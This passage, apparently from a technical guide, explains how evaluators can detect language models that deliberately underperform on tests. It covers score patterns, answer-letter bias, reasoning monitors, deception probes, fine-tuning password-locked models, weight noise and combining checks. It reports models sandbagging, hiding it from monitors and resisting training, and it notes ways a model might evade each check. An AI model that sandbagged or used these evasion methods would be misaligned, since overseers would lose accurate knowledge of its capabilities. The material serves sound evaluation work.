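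The simplest explanation for such a low score is that the model used its knowledge of the correct answers to avoid them. The score doesn't show why the model avoided them, and in this case Claude and Gemini were following an instruction. The evaluator should also check for a faulty answer key, because a perfect model would score zero if a software error shifted every answer in the key by one letter.

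Misleading questions can also push an honest model's score below the floor. The weaker model in Gan and colleagues' study wasn't underperforming deliberately, but it got only 15% of the hardest third of the reasoning questions right, partly because its own failures had counted towards their difficulty. Some of these questions may also have had an especially convincing wrong option. The floor is therefore most reliable for a complete test, and an evaluator using only part of a test should compare the result with those of honest models.

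A model that holds its total score at 55% will not score near the floor on the whole test, but it might on some of the questions. To keep its accuracy curve looking normal, it could withhold correct answers to the hardest questions first. Suppose it gets all 60 of the hardest questions wrong, each with four options. An honest model that guessed would get about 15 of them right, and would have about 3 chances in 100 million of getting none. Checking for scores this far below chance catches only a model that does not leave in a normal number of lucky guesses.

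### Small models told to underperform

Cacioli tested whether language models would score below chance if told to underperform. Cacioli preregistered the study, recording the predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data. Three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, answered 500 questions in each of four subjects. Every question had ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. Cacioli predicted that at least 3 of the 12 combinations of model and subject would score significantly below that. None did, and the lowest score was 15.6%, for Llama on law.

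Qwen and Phi mostly ignored Cacioli's instruction to do badly, and gave the same answer as before to 61–89% of the questions, depending on the subject. Llama did follow it, but favoured the middle options, E and F, instead of avoiding the correct answer. This raised its accuracy by 33 percentage points on physics questions where E was correct.

At least two of the models could avoid correct answers. When Cacioli told the models to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's accuracy fell as low as 2.4% and Phi's as low as 3%. Llama's accuracy didn't fall below chance even then. Qwen and Phi seem not to have interpreted "underperform" as an instruction to find the correct answer and choose another. Claude and Gemini, which are far more capable, did avoid correct answers when asked for a low score, so the small models' results may be weak evidence about frontier models.

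Cacioli's second preregistered study, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, examined whether Llama was choosing positions or wrong answers that happened to be in those positions. The same three models answered 2,000 questions with the options in their original order, and again after Cacioli had rotated each list by a random number of places. To measure how evenly a model's answers were spread over the ten letters, Cacioli used normalised entropy:

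entropy = −Σ q(c) ln q(c) / ln 10,

where q(c) is the share of answers that fall on letter c. It is 1 if the model uses every letter equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

The entropy of Llama's answers fell from 0.972 when it answered normally to 0.681 when Cacioli told it to underperform. Under that instruction, it chose E for 51.2% of the questions. When Cacioli rotated the options, which put a different one at E in every question, it still chose E for 49.9%. After the rotation, it got 72.1% of the questions right when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A, compared with 38% overall when it answered normally.

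The evidence is weaker for individual questions. Cacioli had decided in advance that a model following positions should choose the same letter before and after the rotation more than half the time. Llama did so for 37.3% of the questions and followed the content of its earlier answer for 19.7%, so the planned test was inconclusive. Only Llama underperformed enough for Cacioli to study. The first study found a smaller fall in entropy on the same questions, to 0.793. It is also unknown how often an unusual prompt would lower the entropy of an honest model.

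Entropy over all the answers is less useful for a model that holds its score at 55%, because its correct answers are spread over the letters in the same way as the key. The evaluator can instead look only at the wrong answers. The suspect model in the earlier examples scores 58.5% on 200 questions, so it gets 83 wrong. If there are four options and the key is balanced, an honest model that favours no letter should put about 21 wrong answers on each, with a standard deviation of about 4. A count of 35 on one letter would be suspicious, unless honest reference models favour that letter too. Phi, for example, chose J for 18.8% of its answers when it was trying to do well, nearly twice an even share.

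### Where the wrong answers fall

Gan and colleagues found an even stronger preference for one letter in their 4-billion-parameter model with the adjustable dial. When they set the dial so that the model's accuracy roughly matched a weaker model's, it answered D 46% of the time, while the weaker model chose its most common letter 27% of the time. At the most extreme settings, up to 97% of the errors the dial introduced were answers of D. None of the ordinary models in the study chose any one letter more than 30% of the time. The same training made two Llama models favour A, so the preference for D can't have come from the answer key.

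This bias caused much of the drop in accuracy. The model gives each letter a score before choosing one, and the training had raised D's score by a nearly constant amount. This changed close decisions to D but left confident ones the same. At one setting, correcting for the bias raised accuracy from 52.6% to 73.2%, compared with 89.4% for the original model.

People who read the wrong answers one at a time did not find this pattern. Two annotators sorted 740 responses by type of error, such as miscalculating or misunderstanding the question, without knowing which model had written them. Gan and colleagues compared the models' distributions of error types using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. On the reasoning questions, the divergence between the dialled-down model and the weaker one was 0.00.

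Gan and colleagues cite a deliberately sabotaged model, which had a divergence of 0.21, as evidence that the categories could reveal unnatural errors. That figure covers all the responses, including those on using software tools. On the reasoning questions alone, the divergence was only 0.02, so the annotators' categories may have been too broad to distinguish natural from unnatural errors there.

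The dialled-down model's mistakes looked much more natural when it used software tools, where it had no letter to favour. Gan and colleagues looked at calls that the original model had got right. When the dialled-down model got an input wrong on these calls, it supplied a wrong value 95% of the time and left out a field 5% of the time, compared with 89% and 11% for the weaker model. The divergence over this finer set of error types was 0.09. This result comes from the Qwen family only. A similar test with Llama was inconclusive because the weaker Llama model got just 5.4% of the calls right.

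Prompting can also produce errors with no obvious pattern. When told to answer as a beginner student, GPT-5.6 scored 32%. Its answers were spread over all four letters, with no more than about 29% on any of them, so counting how often it chose each letter would not have distinguished it from an honest model.

A model can reduce a simple statistic if it knows the evaluator is using it. Gan and colleagues showed that the imbalance between answer letters could shrink a great deal while much of the drop in accuracy remained. Cacioli adds that a more sophisticated model might choose its wrong answers by content and leave no positional pattern, so this check may work worst on the models that evaluators worry about most. A strong preference for one letter is still a good reason to investigate, but its absence is only weak evidence that the model is answering honestly.

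### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a model that intends to fail may write down its plan. Such a plan can be better evidence of a target than any pattern of scores. When o3 decided to answer four of ten chemistry questions correctly, it stated both the number and the purpose in its reasoning.

Li and co-authors tested such monitoring in 2025, as described in *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026). They prompted models to sandbag while another model checked their reasoning and answers for inconsistencies. When the sandbagging models weren't told about the monitor, it missed 2–6% of their successful attempts. When they were told about it and tried to hide the sandbagging, it missed 16–36%. Most of the models also sandbagged less successfully when they tried to hide it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* suggests this is because the reasoning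 and the answer come from the same computation, so changing the reasoning can also change the answer.

Those miss rates now look too low for the strongest models. In OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions that the model sandbagged while trying to avoid detection. The two experiments used different questions and monitors, but the gap is large enough that an evaluator shouldn't take innocent-looking reasoning as evidence that a model tried its best.

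*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested several detectors on models trained to hide something. The 13 model organisms were built from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Two did badly on mathematics questions in English but performed normally in other languages. Others had different secrets, such as a belief about the user's gender. The models mentioned their secrets in their reasoning but denied them when asked. GPT-5.5 Pro, which read both the reasoning and the answers, distinguished lies from honest answers with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.5.

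The figure of 0.82 is partly a product of the study's design. To make sure the models were lying, Cooney and colleagues kept only responses whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. This gives an advantage to a detector that reads the reasoning. The detector would probably do worse on a model that kept its plans out of its reasoning.

### Asking the model

An evaluator can ask a model whether it answered wrongly on purpose. A denial is weak evidence, since Cooney and colleagues easily trained models to deny what they were doing. An admission may be false too. When asked direct yes-or-no questions, two ordinary Llama models made false admissions in 3 of 11 and 6 of 11 cases. An evaluator should therefore also ask about things the model is known not to have done and measure how often it admits to them.

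A less direct method is to follow a suspicious answer with 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The evaluator records how strongly the model leans towards yes on each one and gives these numbers to a classifier that has learned how they differ after honest answers and after lies. In Cooney and colleagues' tests, this worked well when a prompt had told the model to lie, but on the models with trained secrets its balanced accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing.

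### Probes of internal activations

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the model is being deceptive. The simplest kind calculates

s = w·h + b,

where h is the list of activations, w gives each of them a weight and b is a constant. Researchers choose the weights so that s is high for examples of lying and low for examples of honesty. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which reports that probes can detect sabotage and deception that a model doesn't put into words, uses probes at six depths in the model and leaves the model itself unchanged.

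Cooney and colleagues tested two probes. One reads the activations while the model gives its answer. For the other, a new design, they ask the model whether it lied in its last message, then read the activations at the point where it replies yes or no. This second probe can be useful even if the reply is false. The table compares the median balanced accuracy of both probes with that of the unrelated questions.

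| Detector | When a prompt told the model to lie | When the model had a trained secret |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

All three detectors did much worse on the trained models than on the prompted ones. A model that holds its score because of something it learned in training would probably be more like the trained models, so the second column is the safer guide. However, nobody had trained even those models to evade the detectors.

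Error rates for probes also depend heavily on where researchers set the alarm threshold. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96% of lies, with false alarms on 1% of ordinary answers. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the published code that set this threshold. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

*AgentDecept* (2026) shows how misleading a single summary figure can be. It tested a probe for detecting falsification by Gemini agents that used software tools. The probe used the activations of an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed records of the agents' work, so the method doesn't need access to the agents' activations. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, where 1 is a perfect score. But when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe detected 56.8% of the falsified records, and at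 1% it detected only 18.9%.

Probes can also fail on some models for no clear reason. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, probes clearly flagged one sandbagging model, failed on another, and gave false alarms on harmless habits such as using double negatives.

A probe that misses most individual lies could still be useful over a whole test. Suppose a probe flags 18.9% of deliberately wrong answers and 1% of all others. The table shows the expected number of flags for the strategies compared at the beginning, on two 200-question forms where the suspect could score 90% and 60%.

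| What the model does | Answers withheld, ordinary form | Flags, ordinary form | Answers withheld, harder form | Flags, harder form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds nothing | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Holds 55% by feedback, gain 9 | 63 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Always withholds 35 points | 70 | 15 | 70 | 15 |
| Always spoils 39% of its correct answers | 70 | 15 | 47 | 10 |
| Imitates a weaker model | 70 | 15 | 60 | 13 |

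The model that regulates its score is flagged far less often on the harder form, because it has less to withhold there. This is the same kind of evidence as a central bank's reserves moving with pressure on its currency. The other sandbagging models are flagged often on both forms, including the imitator and the model that always withholds 35 points, which the checks on scores have trouble detecting.

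These numbers hold only if the probe detects wrong test answers as well as it detects falsification by agents, which is uncertain, and if false alarms are independent. A harmless habit could trigger many false alarms at once. The evaluator should first try the probe on harmless tests that the model has no apparent reason to fail, to see how many flags the model normally gets. The probe may also miss a model that learned its wrong answers by rote because, as Cooney and colleagues point out, such a model might have no internal sense of saying something false.

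## Fine-tuning the model and disturbing its weights

Hints and harder questions change how well a model could do on a test, but not whatever makes it withhold answers. A model's weights, the billions of numbers it acquired in training, contain both its knowledge and any tendency to hide that knowledge. An evaluator who alters a copy of the weights may therefore increase the model's ability, weaken its regulation of its scores, or do both.

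In the formula from the beginning, S = (H + kr)/(1 + k), the suspect model has a target r of 55% and a gain k of 9. Training that raises its honest score H from 90% to 95% therefore raises its measured score S only from 58.5% to 59%, as the hints did. Training that reduces k to zero raises the measured score to 90% without teaching the model anything. Random changes to the weights can also raise the measured score, even if they damage the model. If they cut H to 80% and k to 1, the measured score rises to 67.5%.

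Training can also make a model regulate its scores more strongly. *Propensities Please* shows that a model might sandbag if training documents make it believe that an evaluation measures dangerous abilities. The evaluator therefore needs training examples in which the model answers correctly, with no mention of tests or their consequences.

### Gradual gain, sudden gain or no gain

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small set of examples. Here the examples are demonstrations: questions with correct answers, and often the working too. The evaluator trains the model on a few of them and tests it on new questions.

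A gradual gain suggests that the model is learning. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) compares this to collecting a set of coupons. If a skill has n separate parts and each example covers one of them at random, covering them all takes on average n(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) examples, or about 72 for 20 parts.

A sudden large gain suggests that training has released an ability the model already had. Such a model only has to learn which of several ways of responding the trainer wants, and one example may be enough.

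If the score doesn't change after fine-tuning, the model may have reached a true limit, or it may still be regulating its score. The evaluator can treat fine-tuning like any other disturbance and estimate how much an honest model would have gained.

All three readings can be wrong. A model that always withholds 35 points could learn gradually and look honest. An honest model's score can jump early because the first few examples teach it the answer format. The evaluator should therefore accept correct answers in any format before and after training. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself. Donoway and colleagues add that accuracy alone doesn't distinguish a hidden ability from a missing one, since both can start from the same score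 and improve with more data.

### A learning curve with its uncertainty

The evaluator has to estimate the expected gain from honest models that start near the suspect model's score. The evaluator should train them on the same demonstrations and with the same settings as the suspect, then give them the same test. The figures below are invented to illustrate the comparison.

| Demonstrations | Honest models, average | Suspect, if training releases its ability | Suspect, if it keeps regulating |
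|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.5 | 58.5 | 58.5 |
| 1 | 62 | 84 | 58.5 |
| 4 | 64 | 89 | 58.6 |
| 16 | 67 | 91 | 58.6 |
| 64 | 71 | 92 | 58.7 |
| 256 | 76 | 93 | 58.8 |

After one demonstration, the suspect in the third column has gained 25.5 points and the honest models an average of 3.5. If there are ten honest models and their gains have a standard deviation of 5 points, another honest model's gain should fall within about 5.2 points of that average two times in three. The suspect's gain is 4.2 times that far above the average. If the standard deviation is 10 points instead, the 5.2 points becomes about 10.5, and the suspect's gain is only 2.1 times that far above the average. An honest model might gain that much about once in 30 times.

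The shape of the curve also helps with detection. The suspect model makes 74% of its total gain on the first demonstration, compared with 20% for the honest models. In the last column, the score hardly moves, although 256 demonstrations should have added 17.5 points, which gives a compensation ratio of 0.98. A flat curve is therefore also suspicious when comparable models improve.

Fine-tuning results vary a lot when there are few examples. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been prompted to sandbag. With four demonstrations, its MMLU score averaged 63.6% over five trials, with a standard deviation of 19.3 points. With 16, the average was 73.8% and the standard deviation was 2 points. An evaluator should therefore repeat each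 point on the curve with different demonstrations. If five runs of the suspect model had a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for its 25.5-point gain would run from about 13 to 38 points.

Choosing when to stop training by picking the best score can exaggerate a gain. A score near 60% on 400 questions has a standard error of 2.4 points, so the best of ten independent results would be nearly 4 points too high on average. The overestimate is smaller for saved copies from one training run because they are too similar to be independent, and choosing the stopping point on separate questions easily avoids it.

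### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning can recover a hidden ability. They trained model organisms to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, then tried to recover the ability without using the password.

A password-locked model is an imitator, the kind of sandbagger that passes most checks on scores. Fine-tuning was very effective against it. A single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on programming, mathematics and finding errors in code, while MMLU required a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written solution gives the model more information than a single-letter answer and is harder to memorise.

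The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on demonstrations from an older 7-billion-parameter Llama model ended up better than that Llama, but often well below their own hidden ability. More demonstrations of the same quality didn't close the gap. This is a problem for the abilities that evaluators worry about most, because a model may have a hidden ability that no available person or model can demonstrate well.

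Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct answer. This method needs no demonstrations, but the model must sometimes answer correctly to receive any reward. It worked when the imitated model was reasonably good at the task, but did much worse on mathematics, where the imitated model almost never found a right answer.

The researchers had added these locks by fine-tuning, so more fine-tuning might easily remove them. A behavior learned earlier in training could be harder to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on very small models that learned a toy task from scratch, with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking those models took two to four times as much data, which is still a small amount.

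### Later comparisons

In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) compared several methods on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They measured how much of the gap between the scores with and without the password each method recovered. Fine-tuning recovered 90–103% of the gap on grade-school science questions, and adding random noise to the weights recovered 0–3%.

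Their own method, reference-grafting, recovered 94–101% without any training. It changes the activations while the model processes a question:

new h = h − (h·v)v + tv.

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, and v is a unit vector that separates honest answers from withheld ones. The formula replaces the component of h along v with t, the value found when the model answers honestly. Two to five pairs of honest and withheld examples were enough to find v.

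When Le and colleagues moved the activations gradually from the locked value to the honest one, accuracy stayed low, then rose steeply a little over halfway. This is another reason to expect a sudden gain when training releases an ability. A small push in the right direction may also have no visible effect, so the evaluator shouldn't give up after one weak attempt.

The direction worked across subjects. One derived from grade-school science also released hidden knowledge of hazardous biology. But it didn't carry over between causes of sandbagging. A direction from models prompted to fail recovered about 0% in models with a trained lock. An evaluator who doesn't know why a model is withholding therefore can't rely on a direction taken from an artificial case.

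Almost every method failed on a model that combined a password lock with circuit-breaking, which is extra training that scrambles the model's activations whenever the password is missing. In Le and colleagues' tests, neither grafting nor fine-tuning recovered more than 19% of the gap, although the model still scored within 4 points of the original when given the password. So a model can have an ability and still show little gain after receiving correct demonstrations of it.

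Fine-tuning did much worse in Niyigaba and colleagues' tests on two password-locked Mistral models. Updating all the weights gave average scores of only 28% and 18% on a multiple-choice test. Their main experiments used four demonstrations, which is probably too few for such questions, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds. An evaluator who stopped at four could easily mistake a locked model for one that can't score higher.

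### One demonstration in the UK study

The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* gives the best evidence on whether fine-tuning can distinguish sandbagging models from honest ones. Its researchers took one transcript of Claude Opus solving a task correctly, trained a model on it repeatedly, and kept the version that improved most. Two of the models were sandbagging, Cedar on many kinds of task and Oak only on hacking challenges that required software tools.

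Training on one demonstration of the task fully restored the performance of both Cedar and Oak. Cedar did better after training than it did with its password. Oak gained about 35 points on the hacking challenges from training but only 13 from its password, so the size of a gain can greatly exaggerate how much a model was hiding. The researchers also obtained the Oak result after the blind part of the exercise, when they knew which models were sandbagging.

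Honest models improved as well. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the small Llama model used as a trusted reference gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. At tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% after one demonstration. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves it had seen. The demonstration taught the models something new, but the resulting gain looks just like the release of a hidden ability.

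Training on a different task was less useful. For Cedar, a demonstration from the science questions added 17 points on the hacking challenges. For Oak, training on other tasks did almost nothing, probably because its sandbagging was so narrow. A programming demonstration raised the honest reference model's reasoning score by 10 points, as much as a reasoning demonstration did, so a gain that spreads from one task to another isn't a sign of sandbagging either.

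The researchers also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had restored hidden abilities in some earlier studies. Refusals fell almost to zero, but no model's test scores improved and most scores got worse.

These results are more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. An evaluator who only needs to know what a model can do can report the higher score, and may not care whether the gain came from recovering a withheld ability or learning a new one. But to find out whether the model was withholding ability, the evaluator has to show that the gain was larger than honest models would make on that task.

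### Random noise in the weights

Random damage to a model should usually make it worse. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, reasoned that a sandbagging model might be an exception, because the damage could disrupt the sandbagging before it destroyed the ability underneath. They added random numbers to the weights at about 100 strengths, repeated this with five sets of random numbers, and calculated

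improvement ratio = best score with noise/score without noise.

Honest models had ratios between 1.00 and 1.14. Some ratios were above 1 partly because the best of so many attempts includes some luck. Models prompted to fail had ratios from 1.18 to 10.3, and two password-locked models had ratios of 3.1 and 5. Mistral Large, which was given only a note saying that a high score would prevent its deployment, had a ratio of 1.5.

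The highest ratios are less impressive than they look, because a model that improved by a factor of 10.3 must have started below 10% on a test where guessing would give about 25%. Noise that only made it guess would more than double its score. A model that holds its score at 55% is well above guessing, so its score can rise only if the noise leaves some of its real ability intact.

Later results have mostly been worse. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 where it wasn't, with wide overlap. Le and colleagues found almost no recovery in any of their eleven models. Niyigaba and colleagues got gains of 9 to 29 points on MMLU from three models prompted to sandbag, but a fourth lost a point. Their password-locked models stayed near 16%.

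Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) report another favourable result in *Exploration Hacking*. They added noise to a model they had trained to write faulty code in response to signs of a safety evaluation. At moderate noise levels, its score with those signs present rose briefly, while its score without them only fell. Both scores collapsed at high noise levels.

Noise seems to work best against instructions in a prompt and only occasionally against habits from training. The steep threshold that Le and colleagues found may partly explain this, since a random change rarely pushes the activations far enough in the one direction that matters. A rise in a score well above guessing is still worth following up, but the lack of one means very little.

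The improvement ratio also misses scores that fall unusually little under noise, which a model that regulates its score toward a target might produce. If noise lowered the suspect's honest score from 90% to 70% but left its regulation intact, its measured score would fall only from 58.5% to 56.5%. An honest model that started at 58.5% would probably lose far more. An evaluator should therefore plot the whole curve and look for a score that falls unusually little, as well as for one that rises.

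### Disabling attention heads

A more targeted approach is to switch off the parts of the model that seem involved in sandbagging. Niyigaba and colleagues did this with attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. They ran each model on the same 400 questions with both an honest prompt and a sandbagging prompt, and recorded every head's output.

They then drew a network for each condition, linking the heads whose outputs varied together most strongly, and sorted the heads into groups. Under the sandbagging prompt, heads had fewer links within their own groups in all four models and with all four ways of forming the groups. Rewording the honest prompt changed the links much less, so the different wording alone doesn't explain the drop.

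Niyigaba and colleagues switched off the small share of attention heads that had lost the most links. This raised the MMLU score of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model from 24% to 53% and that of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 27% to 65%. It lowered the models' honest scores by at most 1.25 points. Switching off the same number of random heads left the MMLU scores about the same.

Adjusting only the selected heads, with four demonstrations, brought the Mistral model to 71%, slightly above ordinary fine-tuning, and the results varied much less between trials. On the two password-locked models it reached about 52%, far better than ordinary fine-tuning. But writing the first words of the model's answer for it gave 57% on one of them and 50% on the other, so adjusting the heads gained little over this simpler method.

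The main difficulty is that the method needs an example of the model answering honestly, and the evaluator has no reliable one if the model withholds on every test. For the password-locked models, Niyigaba and colleagues used answers they had started themselves as a rough substitute. Le and colleagues faced the same problem, and a reference they obtained without using the password recovered only about 28% of the gap on dangerous knowledge.

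### Whether a model could resist training

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so the model has some influence over what it learns. A common version has the model try each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the average. If every attempt fails, none is above the average and there is nothing to reinforce. The model's score then stays flat during training, which looks like inability to the evaluator.

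Jang and colleagues trained 14-billion-parameter Qwen models to underperform and then applied reinforcement learning to undo it. Some of the models kept their low scores on the targeted skill while improving at other things, but when models had less preparation, their scores on it rose. The ordinary version of the model improved at the skill under the same procedure, so the training itself was working.

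Supervised training on correct examples restored the same models' performance in 10 steps for biology and about 80 to 100 for programming. The programming examples came from a smaller model, after the researchers filtered out its poor answers. Supervised training supplies the correct answer in each example, so it can work even if the model refuses to try. Jang and colleagues treat this only as a basic check, because an evaluator may not have such examples for a dangerous skill.

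The researchers had trained these models to resist, so the results don't show whether a model would resist without such training. Jang and colleagues also questioned frontier models and found they could reason about holding back in training if they knew enough about how it worked. That experiment tested their reasoning, not whether they could keep holding back through real training.

A model might also resist by performing well during training but still withholding elsewhere. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* raises this possibility and warns that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that sandbag for their own reasons. The evaluator can make this kind of resistance harder by testing the trained model on questions that don't resemble the demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models usually improved on other subjects after training on one, but Oak shows that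 a narrow habit can survive training on other tasks.

When fine-tuning doesn't improve a model's performance, the evaluator can train the model on a related but harmless skill with the same settings. If it learns that skill normally and comparable honest models learn both skills, a true limit on its ability is less likely, though models can still have odd gaps.

### Access and cost

All of these methods require more access to a model than asking it questions does, and outside evaluators usually need the developer's help to use them on the leading commercial models.

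| Method | Access to the model | What the evaluator must supply | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Weights, or a fine-tuning service | One good demonstration for long answers, hundreds for multiple choice | Several training runs for each model |
| Reinforcement learning | Weights, or a fine-tuning service | A reliable grader | 32,000 graded attempts in one of Greenblatt and colleagues' methods |
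| Weight noise | Permission to alter the weights without reading them | Test questions only | About 500 runs of the test |
| Reference-grafting | Internal activations | Two to five pairs of honest and withheld answers | Low, once those pairs exist |
| Disabling attention heads | Internal activations | An honest and a sandbagging condition | 400 questions in each condition, plus testing |

Comparing the suspect with honest models multiplies these figures. The learning curve in the example has five training points with five runs each, so testing the suspect and ten reference models takes 275 training runs. Most of those runs use very few examples and take little compute. Testing the resulting models can take more compute than training them, especially if each task takes a model an hour. With 50 such tasks, the 500 runs for weight noise would take 25,000 hours of model time, while training on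 one demonstration and retesting once would take about 50 hours.

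## Combining the results and stating what they cannot exclude

Every check misses some kind of model, so an evaluator has to run several and interpret the results together. The table below covers four models that all score about 55% on ordinary questions. One number-holder keeps a running tally of its correct answers and uses it to adjust later ones. Another number-holder follows a fixed rule. It estimates the test's difficulty before starting, then randomly spoils a share of its correct answers based on that estimate. The imitator gives a weaker model's answers. The last model is honest, and about 55% is the best it can do.

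| Check | Access needed | Number-holder, running tally | Number-holder, fixed rule | Imitator | Honest weak model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier and harder forms | Every answer, honest reference models | Flat score | Flat score | Normal fall | Normal fall |
| Spread of scores, response to earlier answers | Many forms, each in one conversation | Too steady, errors follow successes | Normal | Normal | Normal |
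| Pile-up under a threshold | Hundreds of scores near it | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | None |
| Randomly announced thresholds | Prompts only | Score follows, if believed | Score follows, if believed | May follow | No effect |
| Undisclosed hints | Prompts, honest reference models | Little gain | Little gain | Normal gain | Normal gain |
| Test disguised as ordinary use | Prompts only | Higher score | Higher score | Higher score | Same score |
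| Pattern of wrong answers | Every answer | May be odd | May be odd | Normal | Normal |
| Probe for deception | Internal activations | Fewer flags on harder forms | Fewer flags on harder forms | Many flags on every form, or few | Few flags |
| Training on a demonstration | Weights or a fine-tuning service | Jump, or almost no gain | Jump, or normal gain | Jump, or almost no gain | Usually a small gain |
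| Noise in the weights | Permission to alter weights | Sometimes rises | Sometimes rises | Rarely rises | Usually falls |

The model with the fixed rule does not correct for ordinary luck, so its scores on fresh random questions vary as much as an honest model's. It still offsets hints, because it takes them into account when it estimates a question's difficulty. But if training on a demonstration teaches it something without removing its habit of withholding, it withholds as many points as before, and its score rises by a normal amount. The model that keeps a tally would cancel that gain.

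If a model lowers its score by imitating a weaker model, its score will track an announced threshold only if it chooses which weaker model to imitate based on that threshold. A probe should flag the imitator about as often on hard forms of the test as on easy ones, unless the imitator memorized its wrong answers.

The pattern of wrong answers depends on how a model chooses them, which has little to do with how it regulates the total.

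The same model can also belong in different columns on different tests. When Gan and colleagues lowered a model's performance, it passed for a weaker model when it used software tools, but on multiple-choice reasoning it matched only the weaker model's score.

### What one positive result is worth

Suppose that 2% of models regulate their scores, and that a check detects 80% of those but also flags 10% of honest models. Person-fit had roughly these detection and false-positive rates against selective sandbagging under the least favourable prompt Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried. Out of 1,000 models, the check would flag 16 of the 20 that regulate their scores and 98 of the 980 honest ones. So only 16 of the 114 flagged models, or 14%, would be regulating their scores.

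If a second check had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent of the first's, it would flag about 12.8 of the 16 models that regulate their scores and 9.8 of the 98 that don't. A model flagged by both checks would then have a 57% chance of regulating its score.

The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after the result = odds before × (detection rate/false-alarm rate).

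Each positive result multiplies the odds by 8, from 2:98 to 16:98 and then to 128:98. A negative result multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, which lowers a 2% chance to about 0.5%.

Nobody knows what share of models regulate their scores, and the 2% is an illustration. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting how often alarms would be correct across a plausible range of base rates. In its example, a defence stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interferes with 1% of harmless interactions. Its interventions are correct 47.6% of the time if 1% of interactions are attacks, but 8.3% if 0.1% are. The next table shows how often the check above would be correct when it raises an alarm, across a range of base rates.

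| Share of models that regulate | After one positive | After two, independent errors | After two, half of false alarms recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 1% |
| 1% | 7% | 39% | 12% |
| 2% | 14% | 57% | 21% |
| 10% | 47% | 88% | 59% |
| 30% | 77% | 96% | 85% |

### Why the checks are not independent

The last column comes from medicine. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a stool test for bowel cancer that patients took twice. Of 1,299 patients without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time, a false-alarm rate of 10%. If the errors had been independent, about a dozen of those patients would have tested positive again, but 63 did. The test detects traces of blood, and a patient who bleeds for a reason other than cancer will often bleed both times.

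Two different checks on a language model should share fewer errors than the same check run twice, but they will share some. Suppose an honest model often reaches the length limit before it answers. It misses easy questions as well as hard ones, so its accuracy falls too little as difficulty rises. Hints barely help, because they don't make it stop sooner. A single demonstration with a short solution teaches it to finish in time, so its score jumps. The length limit has then produced three positive results, even though the model never withheld an answer.

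A poor choice of reference models can cause the same problem. The checks on difficulty, hints and training all compare the suspect model with honest models, and if those models differ too much from it, all three results can be wrong for the same reason.

Psychologists have seen signs of malingering in people with real impairments. *The Bay Area Verbal Learning Test (BAVLT)* describes a memory test with several such signs built in, two of which appeared in a patient with a severe brain injury. The signs work best on people who should perform almost normally, and according to the paper, false alarms are likely to be more common among more impaired patients.

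An evaluator can measure how much the checks' errors overlap by running every check on the same honest models. Among 100 honest models, two checks that each have a 10% false alarm rate should both flag about one model if their errors are independent, and about five if the errors overlap as much as the stool tests' did. If there are too few honest models for this, the evaluator can repeat the calculation for a range of assumed correlations, as Fanshawe and colleagues did.

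It also helps to pick checks that fail for different reasons. For example, a length limit can flatten an accuracy curve, but it can't make a score follow a threshold the evaluator chose at random.

### Fixing the tests in advance

If ten independent checks each flag 10% of honest models, 65% of honest models would fail at least one. But requiring a model to fail all ten would catch only 11% of regulating models. The evaluator should therefore decide before testing which checks to run, what result counts as positive on each, and which combinations of results lead to which verdict.

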